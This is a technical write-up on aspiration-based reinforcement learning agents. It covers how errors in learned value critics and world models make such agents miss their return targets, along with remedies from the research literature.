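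A maximizer can tolerate some error because it only needs to rank the actions correctly. It still picks the best action if every estimate is off by less than half the gap between that action and the runner-up. Much larger errors are also harmless if they are the same for all actions, as with estimates of 100 and 101 for the two arms. But even a small error can make an agent with a target miss it. If the agent's estimate for the better arm is 0.99, it misses by 0.005.

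LRA-DQN, which has a fixed relative position λ and no target, tolerates some of the same estimation errors as the maximizer. With λ = 1/2 it aims halfway between its two estimates, at 0.4, so it pulls the better arm half the time and averages exactly 0.5. Stretching all the estimates in a state by the same factor, or shifting them by the same amount, doesn't change its behavior. The estimates need to be accurate in absolute terms only when someone wants to specify the return in advance.

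Standard training practice doesn't check for this. Developers usually judge an agent by its score, which stops rising once the agent's ranking of the actions has settled. In the bandit and boat race that Dumas used, the score stopped rising while the critics' estimates were still too low.

### The error formula

The SatisfIA publications do not seem to contain a formula for how far estimation errors make the agent miss its target. The derivation below is not from those publications, but it only repeats the steps of their proof without assuming exact values.

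Let Q⁻ and Q⁺ be the learned lower and upper bounds for an action, and V⁻ and V⁺ the learned bounds for a state. Each critic has a Bellman residual, the gap between its estimate for an action and what really follows on average:

δ⁻ = average of [ r + γV⁻(s′) ] − Q⁻(s, a)

δ⁺ = average of [ r + γV⁺(s′) ] − Q⁺(s, a)

The real environment produces these averages. A positive residual means the estimate for the action was too low compared with the reward and the estimate for the next state.

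Now let the agent take an action whose aspiration lies at relative position λ between Q⁻ and Q⁺. Rescaling puts the next aspiration at the same relative position between V⁻(s′) and V⁺(s′), so

average of [ r + γE(s′) ] = (1 − λ)(Q⁻ + δ⁻) + λ(Q⁺ + δ⁺) = E(s, a) + (1 − λ)δ⁻ + λδ⁺

With exact values both residuals are zero and the aspiration comes out right on average, as in the original proof. Otherwise, each step shifts the expected result by a weighted average of the two residuals. The agent has no way to notice the shift, so it goes on to pursue the wrong aspiration, and the shifts add up:

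expected return − target = expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ [ (1 − λ)δ⁻ + λδ⁺ + κ ]

Here λ, δ⁻, δ⁺ and κ take their values at step t. The term κ is the change in aspiration caused by clipping, which equals the average of the action-aspirations the agent chooses between minus its state-aspiration. It is zero whenever the agent has a candidate on each side of its aspiration. It is nonzero if the target lies outside the learned interval at the start, and may be nonzero if two separately trained critics cross, so that the "lower" bound for some action exceeds the upper one. In Dumas's early training runs, clipping caused the loss of 4 from the aspiration.

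If every residual is at most ε in absolute value and κ is always zero, each shift is at most ε. The miss is then at most Tε over T steps without discounting, or ε/(1 − γ) with discounting. The same algebra works for several quantities when the target is a single point. The two residuals are replaced by one for each corner of the simplex, and the bound holds for each quantity separately. But the number of value functions to learn grows quickly. Three quantities need four reference policies with three value functions each, or twelve in all.

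In the example with the two arms, the better arm has a residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.625, which gives a miss of 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125, as before. In the apple example, the robot's estimates are all half of what they should be. Its estimate for walking, [1.5, 3], has no residual because it matches the estimate for the market, which is also half of what it should be. The whole error comes from the market, where the robot estimates a pack at 1.5 apples but the pack contains three. The residuals are 1.5 for one pack and 3 for two packs. Weighted by their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, they add up to the 2.5 apples by which the robot overshoots.

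Now suppose that the robot's estimates are exact except for the bus ride, whose true interval is [2, 4]. If the upper critic's estimate is 5, a target of 2.5 lies only a sixth of the way up the interval. At the market the robot then aims for 3.5 apples, and since it gets there two times out of three, it averages 2.33. The formula gives the same result: δ⁺ is 4 − 5 = −1, λ is 1/6, and 2.5 − 1/6 is 2.33. Other errors in the same interval have different effects:

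| Estimated interval for the bus | Average for target 2.5 | Average for target 3 | Average for target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4], correct | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| [2, 5], upper end too high | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| [1, 5], too wide | 2.75 | 3 | 3.25 |
| [2.5, 3.5], too narrow | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| [0, 4], lower end much too low | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The robot brings home too little if the upper bound is too high, and too much if the lower bound is too low. The results move towards the middle if the interval is too wide on both sides, and away from the middle if the interval is too narrow.

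The bound is loose in this example: with two steps and an error of 1, it allows a miss of two apples, while the actual miss is a sixth of an apple. The bound can become useless over long tasks. The Pong agent DηN had a discount factor of 0.997, for which 1/(1 − γ) is about 333. If an aspiration-based agent played Pong with that discount factor, an error of 0.01 points per step could add up to more than three points, about as wide as the whole range of returns worth requesting.

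The miss would be that large only if every error had the same sign. Residuals that are positive in some states and negative in others largely cancel over an episode. Small errors with a consistent sign are therefore more dangerous than larger errors with mixed signs, and the usual way of training critics produces consistent ones.

### Which errors count

When a critic learns the value of a maximizing policy, its training target includes the highest estimate among the next state's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a state whose actions are all equally good. Suppose two such actions are both worth 1, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is 1.2, so the highest estimate averages 1.1. Similarly, the lowest estimate, which the minimizing policy's critic uses,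 averages 0.9. The agent's interval therefore averages [0.9, 1.1], although the only achievable return is 1. With ten equally good actions, it is almost always [0.8, 1.2].

Noise therefore widens the interval at both ends and makes unreachable targets look feasible. In this state, an agent with an aspiration of 1.1 accepts that target without a warning and gets only 1.

*ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower limit for the overestimation in Q-learning on a simple slot-machine task. It is of the order of

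σ √(k log k) / √n

where σ is the noise in the rewards, k the number of actions and n the number of episodes. Going from 4 to 16 actions nearly triples this limit, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) also traces overestimation to the critic's uncertainty, which suggests that it will be worst where the agent has the least data.

The inflated estimate spreads backwards to earlier states but leaves no residual there, because the earlier estimates agree with the later ones. The residual appears only when the agent reaches the noisy state and takes the action whose estimate was too high. A critic can therefore have tiny residuals at nearly every step and still make the agent miss its target by a wide margin.

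Rescaling also works with bounds from other policies, so one remedy is to choose reference policies whose values are easier to learn. Accuracy is then a reason, along with safety, to prefer milder policies to a maximizer and a minimizer. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that adds random noise to the next state's values during training. The estimates settled above the true optimum when the training target used the maximum of these values. The noise had very little effect when the target instead used the average over the policy's own actions, because the noise averages out.

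A policy that imitates people would get this full benefit, but the milder policies in LRAR-DQN get much less of it because their training targets still contain both the highest and the lowest estimate. If noise raises the highest estimate by b and lowers the lowest by b, the target at relative position λ is off by (2λ − 1)b. This error is still 80% of the maximizer's bias at λ = 0.9 and is zero only at λ = 1/2.

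The sum in the formula runs over the states that the aspiration-based agent visits and the actions it takes there, which may be quite different from those in the critics' training data. In the apple example, the maximizing policy walks to the market and the minimizing policy stays at home. Neither takes the bus except when exploring at random, but a robot with a target of 2.5 may well take it every week. Both critics could then have a very low training error and still have a bad estimate for taking the bus. Dumas proposes continuing to train both critics on the combined agent's own episodes, which would give them data on the states and actions that the sum covers.

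LRAR-DQN's designer can change the target without retraining, but a new target leads the agent to different states, where the critics may be less accurate.

### How far off deep critics are

Published studies of critics often measure the bias of a maximizer's critic, which is closely related to the miss of an aspiration-based agent, though they do not measure the miss itself. If λ is 1 at every step, the agent always aims for the top of its interval and so follows the upper reference policy. The formula then gives its miss as that policy's true value minus the critic's estimate, which is the reported bias with the sign reversed.

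In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained agents on 57 Atari games and compared the predicted action values with the returns the agents then achieved. Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The amounts are hard to compare across games because each game has its own scale of returns.

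Critics for real robots also overestimate returns. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines HIL-SERL, a method in which people step in to correct the robot during training. Across five tasks, its critic's average overestimate of the measured return ranged from 0.019 to 0.114 and was largest on an insertion task. The comparison covers stretches of poor behavior in episodes where a person intervened and the robot eventually succeeded. The measured returns include the effect of human help, so the critic probably overestimates what the robot could do alone by even more.

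The best evidence about lower bounds comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. The agent pushes the cost down whenever it exceeds the limit, so noise should make its cost critic underestimate the cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this for two established algorithms by comparing each cost estimate with the average over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They found consistent and significant underestimation in various environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already reported severe underestimation for another algorithm, using averages over 100 episodes.

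These cost critics evaluate a policy that is also trained to earn reward, so they differ somewhat from the lower critic of an aspiration-based agent. A pure minimizer takes the lowest estimate at every step, so its bias would probably be stronger. As with a target, the size of the estimates matters for a cost limit. If the critic estimates that a dangerous action's cost is below the limit when the true cost is above it, the agent will take the action, even if the critic ranks all the actions correctly.

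Critics can be badly calibrated even when their training targets contain no maximum or minimum. *Start Classifying* (2026) studies critics that predict how likely a language model is to solve a mathematics problem, given what the model has written so far. The paper measures the true chance of success by letting the model continue 256 times from the same point. For a critic trained in the usual way, by minimizing squared error, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 0.26 on average when similar predictions were grouped together. On attempts that failed, this critic predicted an average 60% chance of success.

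An agent that aimed to succeed half the time and relied on such a critic could easily miss its target by a comparable amount. The models in this study had only 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

### Remedies that work at both ends

Double Q-learning, the oldest remedy for overestimation, trains two critics. The first picks the action that looks best in the next state, and the second estimates that action's value. If their errors are independent, the second critic is no more likely to overestimate the chosen action than any other. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network as its second critic, so the two critics' errors remain similar. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained both critics, as two outputs of one network. This lowered overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the score in 47.

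The same method should work for a lower critic. One critic picks the action with the lowest estimated value, and the other evaluates that action, which raises the estimate of the minimum. An aspiration-based agent would then need four value functions instead of two.

Separating the critics can go too far. When the team put them into entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low. In an aspiration-based agent, the corresponding error at both ends would make the interval too narrow, which exaggerates the agent's response to its target, as in the table. In a test on 11 games, giving the two critics separate memories brought the shared network's overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered the score. Someone building an aspiration-based agent might accept the lower score, although a developer who wants a high score would not. Researchers working on maximizers usually chose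 settings by score, so their recommendations need checking before anyone adopts them for aspiration-based agents.

*Start Classifying* tests another remedy, HL-Gauss, in which the critic assigns a probability to each of 101 bins that divide the range of possible values. Its estimate is the average over the bins, weighted by probability. During training, the critic learns to match a small bell curve around the observed value, so nearby bins also get some weight. Compared with the squared-error critic, the average calibration error was 18% lower, at 0.21, and the largest error in any group of predictions fell from 0.42 to 0.30. The improvement was greatest when the true chance of success was below one half, where the squared-error critic was far too optimistic.

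HL-Gauss has no built-in bias toward higher or lower estimates, so it suits both critics equally well. It also keeps every estimate within the range of the bins, which limits how far noise can widen the interval. But an average error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 is still large. The critics in the study predicted the success of the current policy, so it is unclear whether the gain would be similar for a critic that learns a maximum or a minimum.

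### Remedies that only lower the estimates

Many popular algorithms counter overestimation by deliberately lowering their value estimates. Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3, a standard algorithm built on this idea, can underestimate values. This usually isn't a problem for a maximizer, as long as it doesn't change which action has the highest estimate.

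In an aspiration-based agent, the same code would make the lower critic less accurate, because its estimates already tend to be too low. Suppose that noise has widened the interval for the bus ride from [2, 4] to [1, 5], and that the designer applies a remedy that lowers both estimates by 1. The interval becomes [0, 4], so the upper end is now correct but the lower end is further off. For a target of 2.5 apples, the robot's average rises from 2.75 to 3.25, which triples the miss. Even if the remedy corrects only the upper critic, the interval becomes [1, 4] and the average is 3, which is still further from the target than with no remedy.

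Distributional critics, which learn the whole distribution of returns as DηN does, do not avoid the problem by themselves. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) argues that overestimation in these critics affects whole regions of the predicted distribution, and uses a clipped pair of critics to lower the estimates. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) lowers them by discarding the largest values in the target distribution, and performance dropped substantially without this step.

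The lower critic needs the reverse of each remedy, either taking the higher of two estimates or dropping the smallest values from the target distribution. Constrained reinforcement learning has several methods that raise estimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains several cost critics independently and uses an upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, also train their cost critic to be pessimistic. The method of Gao and colleagues stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates, which is roughly what an aspiration-based agent needs.

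These methods can be crude because a constrained agent that overestimates a cost only behaves too cautiously and loses some reward. An aspiration-based agent misses its target whether the correction is too strong or too weak. The study that discusses TD3 offers a more suitable tool, a weighted combination of estimates whose weights control the bias. It finds that overestimation helps in some environments and underestimation in others, so it does not aim for zero bias. A designer could still set the weights separately for each of the two critics and adjust them until the measured bias disappears.

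### Correcting a finished critic

Another option is to correct the critic after training, without changing the training itself. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by their estimated value and require only that the residuals average zero within each group. They fit a curve that maps each old estimate to a new one. To do this, they collect fresh transitions, compute the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state for each one, and average these sums over states with similar old estimates. Because the correction also changes the next state's estimate, they repeat the procedure several times.

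This works in both directions, and it suits reference policies because it assumes a fixed policy. It needs much less data than training a network, since the curve has only one input. However, if a critic gives a good state and a bad state the same estimate, no curve can separate them. The bound on the remaining value error also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), so small errors can still add up over long tasks.

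In synthetic tests where training had stopped too early, the correction reduced the squared value error by about 20%. In a harder test, a neural network estimated the values of eleven policies using data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The correction reduced the calibration error by 21% to 23%, but it reduced the error in the policies' estimated overall values by only about 2%. Van der Laan and Kallus conclude that, for a reasonably well-trained critic, the correction mainly makes the estimates more consistent with one another.

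For an aspiration-based agent, the error formula suggests instead grouping steps that have the same t and the same λ. The agent hits its target on average if, within each group, both residuals average zero and κ is always zero, even if individual estimates are wrong. One could therefore record the agent's own episodes, group the steps this way, and correct each critic within each group. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would take more than one round, because correcting the critics changes the agent's aspirations and therefore the states it visits.

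## Planning with a learned world model and incomplete observations

An agent can learn a world model first and compute its feasibility intervals from that, instead of learning the intervals directly from experience. It can then use the 2024 algorithm, which starts from such a model. The agent can also practise the maximizing and minimizing reference policies inside the model, where they do no harm, and predict the side effects of its candidate actions. But the algorithm's proof requires exact transition probabilities and a state that the agent can observe, and a learning agent usually has neither.

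### A wrong probability

Suppose the apple robot's model gives the bus a probability of 2/3 of reaching the market in time, but the true probability is 1/2. If the robot has a target of 2.5 apples and takes the bus, it will still have an aspiration of 3.75 if it gets there, as in the original example. But it now averages 1/2 × 3.75 = 1.875 apples, a quarter below the target. The target was achievable, since the true interval is [1.5, 3]. With the right probability, the robot would have arrived with an aspiration of 5.

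More generally, if the model's probability is p̂ and the true one is p, the robot averages 2.5 × p/p̂ apples, as long as the target lies inside the interval it computes. If the true probability is 1/2, an estimate from 100 recorded bus trips is typically off by about 0.05, which makes the robot's average miss the target by about 10%, or a quarter of an apple.

The robot cannot find the mistake by checking its calculations, because its intervals satisfy the model's Bellman equation. A Bellman residual appears only when the average uses the real bus's behavior instead of the model's prediction. The mistake would not affect a maximizing robot, because it would walk even if the model were correct. It would also not affect a robot that mixes staying at home with walking, since the model is right about both. The freedom to choose candidate actions, which the project wants to use for safety, could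 therefore also improve accuracy if the agent preferred actions whose outcomes it can predict well.

### How model error grows with the horizon

The standard result on this question is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for an environment and a model that share the same states and actions and have rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of a single step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. For the bus, this sum is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Then, for every policy and every starting state,

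| true value − value in the model | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)

The lemma compares the value of the same policy in two environments. An aspiration-based agent hits its target exactly in its own model, so the difference between the policy's values in the model and the real environment is the amount by which the agent misses its target in reality. The agent's choices also depend on its current aspiration, but the lemma still applies if the state includes the aspiration.

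The term 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this number, and the effect of transition errors grows with its square, because a wrong next state can affect the rewards for the rest of the episode. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some researchers let their models run for fewer than ten steps at a time.

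For long tasks the bound quickly becomes useless. With γ = 0.997, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.01, it allows an error of about 554, although no policy can earn more than 333. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace more probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution of states, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε_T/2 per step and can never fall below zero. This gives the bound

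1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ (1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, this bound allows an error of 208, which is still 62% of the largest possible return. Lobel and Parr show that no tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions, because the error equals the bound for one pair of environments. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward.

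Such a case is unusually bad, and *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that learned models accumulate errors less badly than their reputation suggests. It gives a version of the lemma in which the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, and calls this the best possible in general. This is compatible with the quadratic rate, which assumes that the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, so the possible return also grows with the horizon. If the return has a fixed ceiling, for instance because an episode ends in one success or one failure, the error grows linearly.

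The model also only needs to be accurate for the states and actions that the policy encounters in the real environment. The finite-horizon version in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) adds up, over those states and actions, the differences between the next state's average value under the model and its average value in the real environment.

Learned models often go wrong over long stretches. *A Note on Loss Functions* suggests that this may be because their one-step error, measured as the lemma requires, is already larger than it looks during training. For example, a model that predicts camera images but places every object one pixel too far to the left has a tiny error by ordinary measures of image quality. But it gives no probability to the image that really follows, so its ε_T is 2, the highest possible value. *Understanding Rollout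 Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a reward predictor that is accurate at every step still gives biased returns because the imagined states it receives have drifted away from the real ones.

### Models that learn only what good play requires

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing agent that searches through many possible sequences of moves before it acts. For each sequence, its model predicts only rewards, values and action probabilities, not images.

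A model is value equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions if it gives the same Bellman updates for them, and it can then replace the environment for that set. This principle seems to suit rescaling, which works only with values. For each action the agent takes, its model must give the right average of r + V(s′) for both the lower and the upper reference policy. The model does not need to represent anything that affects neither average.

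But MuZero learns from its own play, which keeps improving. An apple robot trained this way would soon walk to the market and buy two packs every time. Its value estimates would estimate the returns of its own policy, and its recent data would contain little about the bus or how many apples a single pack holds, which a robot with a target of 2.5 needs to know.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how serious this is by comparing the returns that learned models predicted for short action sequences with the real returns. The study trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over a few steps, and the error grew steadily up to the five or ten steps on which the models had trained. For other action sequences, the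 error was larger the less likely the agent was to choose them.

He et al. also let the agents search without the policy prior, the learned preference that steers the search towards the agent's usual moves. This worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the prior helps partly by keeping the search in areas where the model is accurate. An aspiration-based agent would often have to leave those areas, because meeting a target below the maximum requires actions that a strong player avoids.

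Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned MuZero's internal states back into images for two board games and three Atari games. The images became less accurate the further the model looked ahead. They were also less accurate for positions from early in training, when the agent still played badly, than for recent ones. These early positions are probably the closest in the data to those an agent with a low target would encounter, so the result suggests that the model would be unreliable for such an agent.

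MuZero still plays very well with this model. Guei and colleagues attribute this to its search, which corrects many of the errors. MuZero also starts planning from a real observation before every move. A fresh observation would only partly help an aspiration-based agent, because it would correct the agent's estimate of the state but not the effect of earlier errors on the aspiration it carries forward.

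MuZero's training method also has a flaw. It reduces the squared difference between the value of a predicted next state and a value obtained from real experience. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that this can produce a wrong model if the model draws its next states at random. The squared difference between two random draws also penalizes the model's own randomness, so training favours models with too little of it.

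The bus makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the true probability of reaching the market be 2/3, let the market be worth 6 apples and home 0, and let q be the model's probability of reaching the market. The two draws differ by 6 whenever one is the market and the other is home, so the expected squared difference is

36 × [ q × 1/3 + (1 − q) × 2/3 ] = 24 − 12q

This is smallest at q = 1, so training would produce a model in which the bus always arrives. A robot that took the bus with a target of 3.5 would then average 2.33 apples.

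Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. A deterministic model avoids the problem, and they prove that such a model can predict one-step values correctly even in a random environment. For the bus, a single imaginary next state would be enough, as long as it was worth 2 apples under the minimizing policy and 4 under the maximizing one. The correction ensures only that the average over next states is right. Rescaling also needs the value of the particular state that the agent reaches, so the designer would have to train ordinary critics alongside the model, as Voelcker and colleagues recommend anyway.

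A designer could give a MuZero-style model one value output for each reference policy and train it on data from all of those policies, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Learned world models in 2025 and 2026

Other agents learn models that predict the observations themselves. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to predict Minecraft video and then trained its policy on play simulated by that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

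An upper reference policy could learn from imagined outcomes, as Dreamer 4 does, without ever acting in the real world. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about training a maximizer there. Dreamer 4 also begins with a policy that imitates the recorded players, which could serve as a mild reference policy. But the finished agent maximizes a learned reward. Its policy training uses only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so its success is weak evidence that its value estimates are the right size.

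Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested whether strong agents have models that are good enough to use on their own. They reproduced five agents that learn by alternating between real play and imagined play, froze each agent's finished model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Then they let the new policy play the real game, in which the return runs from −21 to 21:

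| Agent | Return of the original agent | Return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the imagined games, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason. Each result comes from a single trained agent, but the pattern also appears in games other than Pong. For the four agents that Lu and colleagues tested on 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in at least 22 games.

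They suggest that such a model doesn't have to be a reliable simulator, because during training it only has to generate experience close to the current policy's, and new real data keep correcting it. Their test of this explanation gave mixed results, since freezing the model partway through training hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus. Whatever the reason, a designer who adds reference policies to a finished world model would be repeating this experiment. The new upper policy would probably look much better inside the model than it is, which would make the upper bound far too high.

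Lu and colleagues repaired some of the damage by giving extra weight to the image region around the ball, which improved the new policies for four of the five architectures. The score of DIAMOND's policy rose from −9.6 to −1.0 in a comparison that used the same recorded games for both versions. However, the designer has to know in advance that the ball matters, and a score of −1.0 is still far below 21.

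Robotics provides more direct evidence on whether predicted returns have the right size. Researchers run a robot's policy inside a video world model, count the imagined successes and compare them with real trials. They usually measure agreement by correlation, which is the central measure in *GigaWorld-1* (2026). But correlation is unaffected by scale, so a model that halved every success rate would still correlate perfectly with the real trials, and an agent that planned with it could miss its target by a factor of two. *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several agents at once, plots "score calibration" after putting predicted and real returns on a common standardized scale. These plots test whether the predictions rank the plans correctly, but standardizing removes any error in their overall level.

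In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six robot policies, each tested in 90 sessions, had a correlation of 0.983. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team reports in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that its video model ranked eight policies correctly, with a strong linear correlation, but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Both world models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead made the tasks easier than they were in reality, although this test included only five real attempts per policy and task.

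In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trace such optimism to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model that has rarely encountered a failed grasp may show the object rising with the gripper even when the gripper missed it. When they altered recorded robot movements so that some would fail, human judges found implausible interactions in 48% of the resulting videos. Further training against a network that had learned to detect such defects reduced the figure to 6%. An agent with an intermediate target, such as succeeding half the time, needs accurate predictions for failed attempts, which demonstrations rarely include.

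In a simple enough task, a model can predict the sizes accurately too. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) predicted the scores of seven policies on PushT, a simulated pushing task scored from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.01. For harder tasks, the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes methods that alternate between improving the policy and correcting the model with data from that policy. An aspiration-based agent could do the same by collecting data with its own mixture of actions, which would provide data where the simulation lemma requires the model to be accurate.

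### Several models at once

Designers often train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same data but, for example, from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose the robot has to take the bus, and one of its two models gives a probability of 1/2 of reaching the market while the other gives 2/3. To average 2.5 apples overall, the robot must buy an average of five apples at the market if the first model is right, and 3.75 if the second is. No policy does both, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will meet an exact target.

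The robot can guarantee a range. If the user accepts any average from 2 to 3 apples, the robot can aim for 4.2 at the market. It then averages 2.1 apples under the first model and 2.8 under the second.

A designer could apply the algorithm for several quantities to an ensemble of world models, although Dima and colleagues do not discuss ensembles. The designer would treat the return under each model as a separate quantity, so a policy's value would be a list with one entry per model. The weights in the mixture of reference policies do not depend on which next state occurs, so they can be factored out of the expectation under each model, even though the models assign different probabilities to the next states. If the agent starts from an achievable list whose entries all lie in the target range, its expected return lies in that range under every model, and therefore in reality if one of the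 models is correct.

The method takes a lot of computation. With five models, it requires six reference policies with five value functions each, or thirty in all. If no policy satisfies the range under every model, the range is too narrow for what the agent knows, and the agent could report this to the user. The method's weak point is that it relies on one of the models being correct. If all the models learned from successful demonstrations, they may make similar predictions that are all too optimistic.

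A less cautious agent could give each model a weight. With equal weights, the bus arrives with probability 7/12, so the robot aims for about 4.29 apples at the market. Its expected return, averaged over the two models, is 2.5, but over many trips it will average either 2.14 or 2.86, depending on which model is right. Each trip also gives it evidence about this, so the agent can treat the correct model as a hidden fact to learn about. The same approach works for other hidden facts.

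### From states to beliefs

SatisfIA describes its environments as fully or partially observed, but the proof by Dima and colleagues covers only full observation. The standard framework for the other case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent does not see the state. After each action, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state. It keeps a belief state b, which gives each hidden state a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

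b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × sum over s of [ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ]

The symbol ∝ means that the agent divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave. The rover initially assigns equal probability to a tunnel being rocky or clear. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, so when it detects rocks, the rover's probability for rocks rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

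The proof carries over almost unchanged if beliefs are exact and the number of steps is fixed, because the belief can take the place of the state. The agent always knows its belief because it computes it from its own actions and observations. The probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action. If there are finitely many actions and observations, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs from its starting belief within the time limit. If each belief is paired with its time step, the agent never returns to an earlier pair.

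Backward induction then gives intervals for beliefs instead of states, and λ again factors out of the average, which is now over possible observations. Rescaling uses only expected rewards, so it works even if the agent can't see the rewards it receives, which would make the hard update impossible. The guarantee covers the average over many episodes in which hidden states occur with the probabilities in the starting belief. A wrong starting belief therefore causes the same kind of error as a wrong transition probability.

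Planning is difficult because the agent can have so many different beliefs. With 5 actions, 10 possible observations and 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁷ different histories, and each can lead to a different belief. Any practical agent has to approximate, and some obvious approximations fail badly.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent may open one of two doors. One hides a prize of 10 and the other hides nothing. The agent has no information about which is which, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half.

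If the prize is on the left, the agent can get anything from 0 to 10 on average, depending on how often it opens the left door. If the prize is on the right, the same is true of the right door. Each hidden state alone has the interval [0, 10]. An agent that computes an interval for each hidden state and averages them by its belief therefore also gets [0, 10], and a target of 8 looks easy. But if it opens the left door with probability q, its expected return is

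1/2 × 10q + 1/2 × 10 (1 − q) = 5

The result is 5 for every q, so the true interval from this belief is the single point 5, and the agent misses its target by 3 whatever it does.

The upper end of the averaged interval assumes a policy that always opens the door on the same side as the prize, which the agent cannot do because it doesn't observe where the prize is. Averaging over hidden states never makes the interval too narrow, because an agent that knows the hidden state can always ignore it, but it often makes the interval too wide at both ends. A designer could get intervals that are too wide by training the critics on a simulator's full state and then using them in an agent that has only a camera.

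The same mistake makes information look worthless. Suppose the agent can first read a sign that points to the right door four times out of five. Opening the door the sign indicates is then worth 8 on average, and opening the other is worth 2, so the interval for reading the sign is [2, 8]. The target of 8 is now just achievable. For a target of 6.5, λ is 0.75, so the agent reads the sign and then follows it with probability λ. An agent that starts with [0, 10] has no reason to read the sign, because it already treats every target up to 10 as feasible.

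### Carrying a budget from step to step

In this setting, an aspiration-based agent is most similar to a constrained agent, which maximizes reward within a cost limit. Ho and colleagues show that when states are hidden, such an agent can behave in a way few designers would want.

In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover can choose between tunnel A, which offers more reward but may be rocky, and tunnel B, which is certainly clear. Rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. The expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the rover's sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it indicates a clear tunnel. Both readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5. This satisfies the limit, so the optimal policy is to enter tunnel A even after the sensor has indicated rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".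 If the rover planned again after that reading, with the same limit of 5, it would choose tunnel B.

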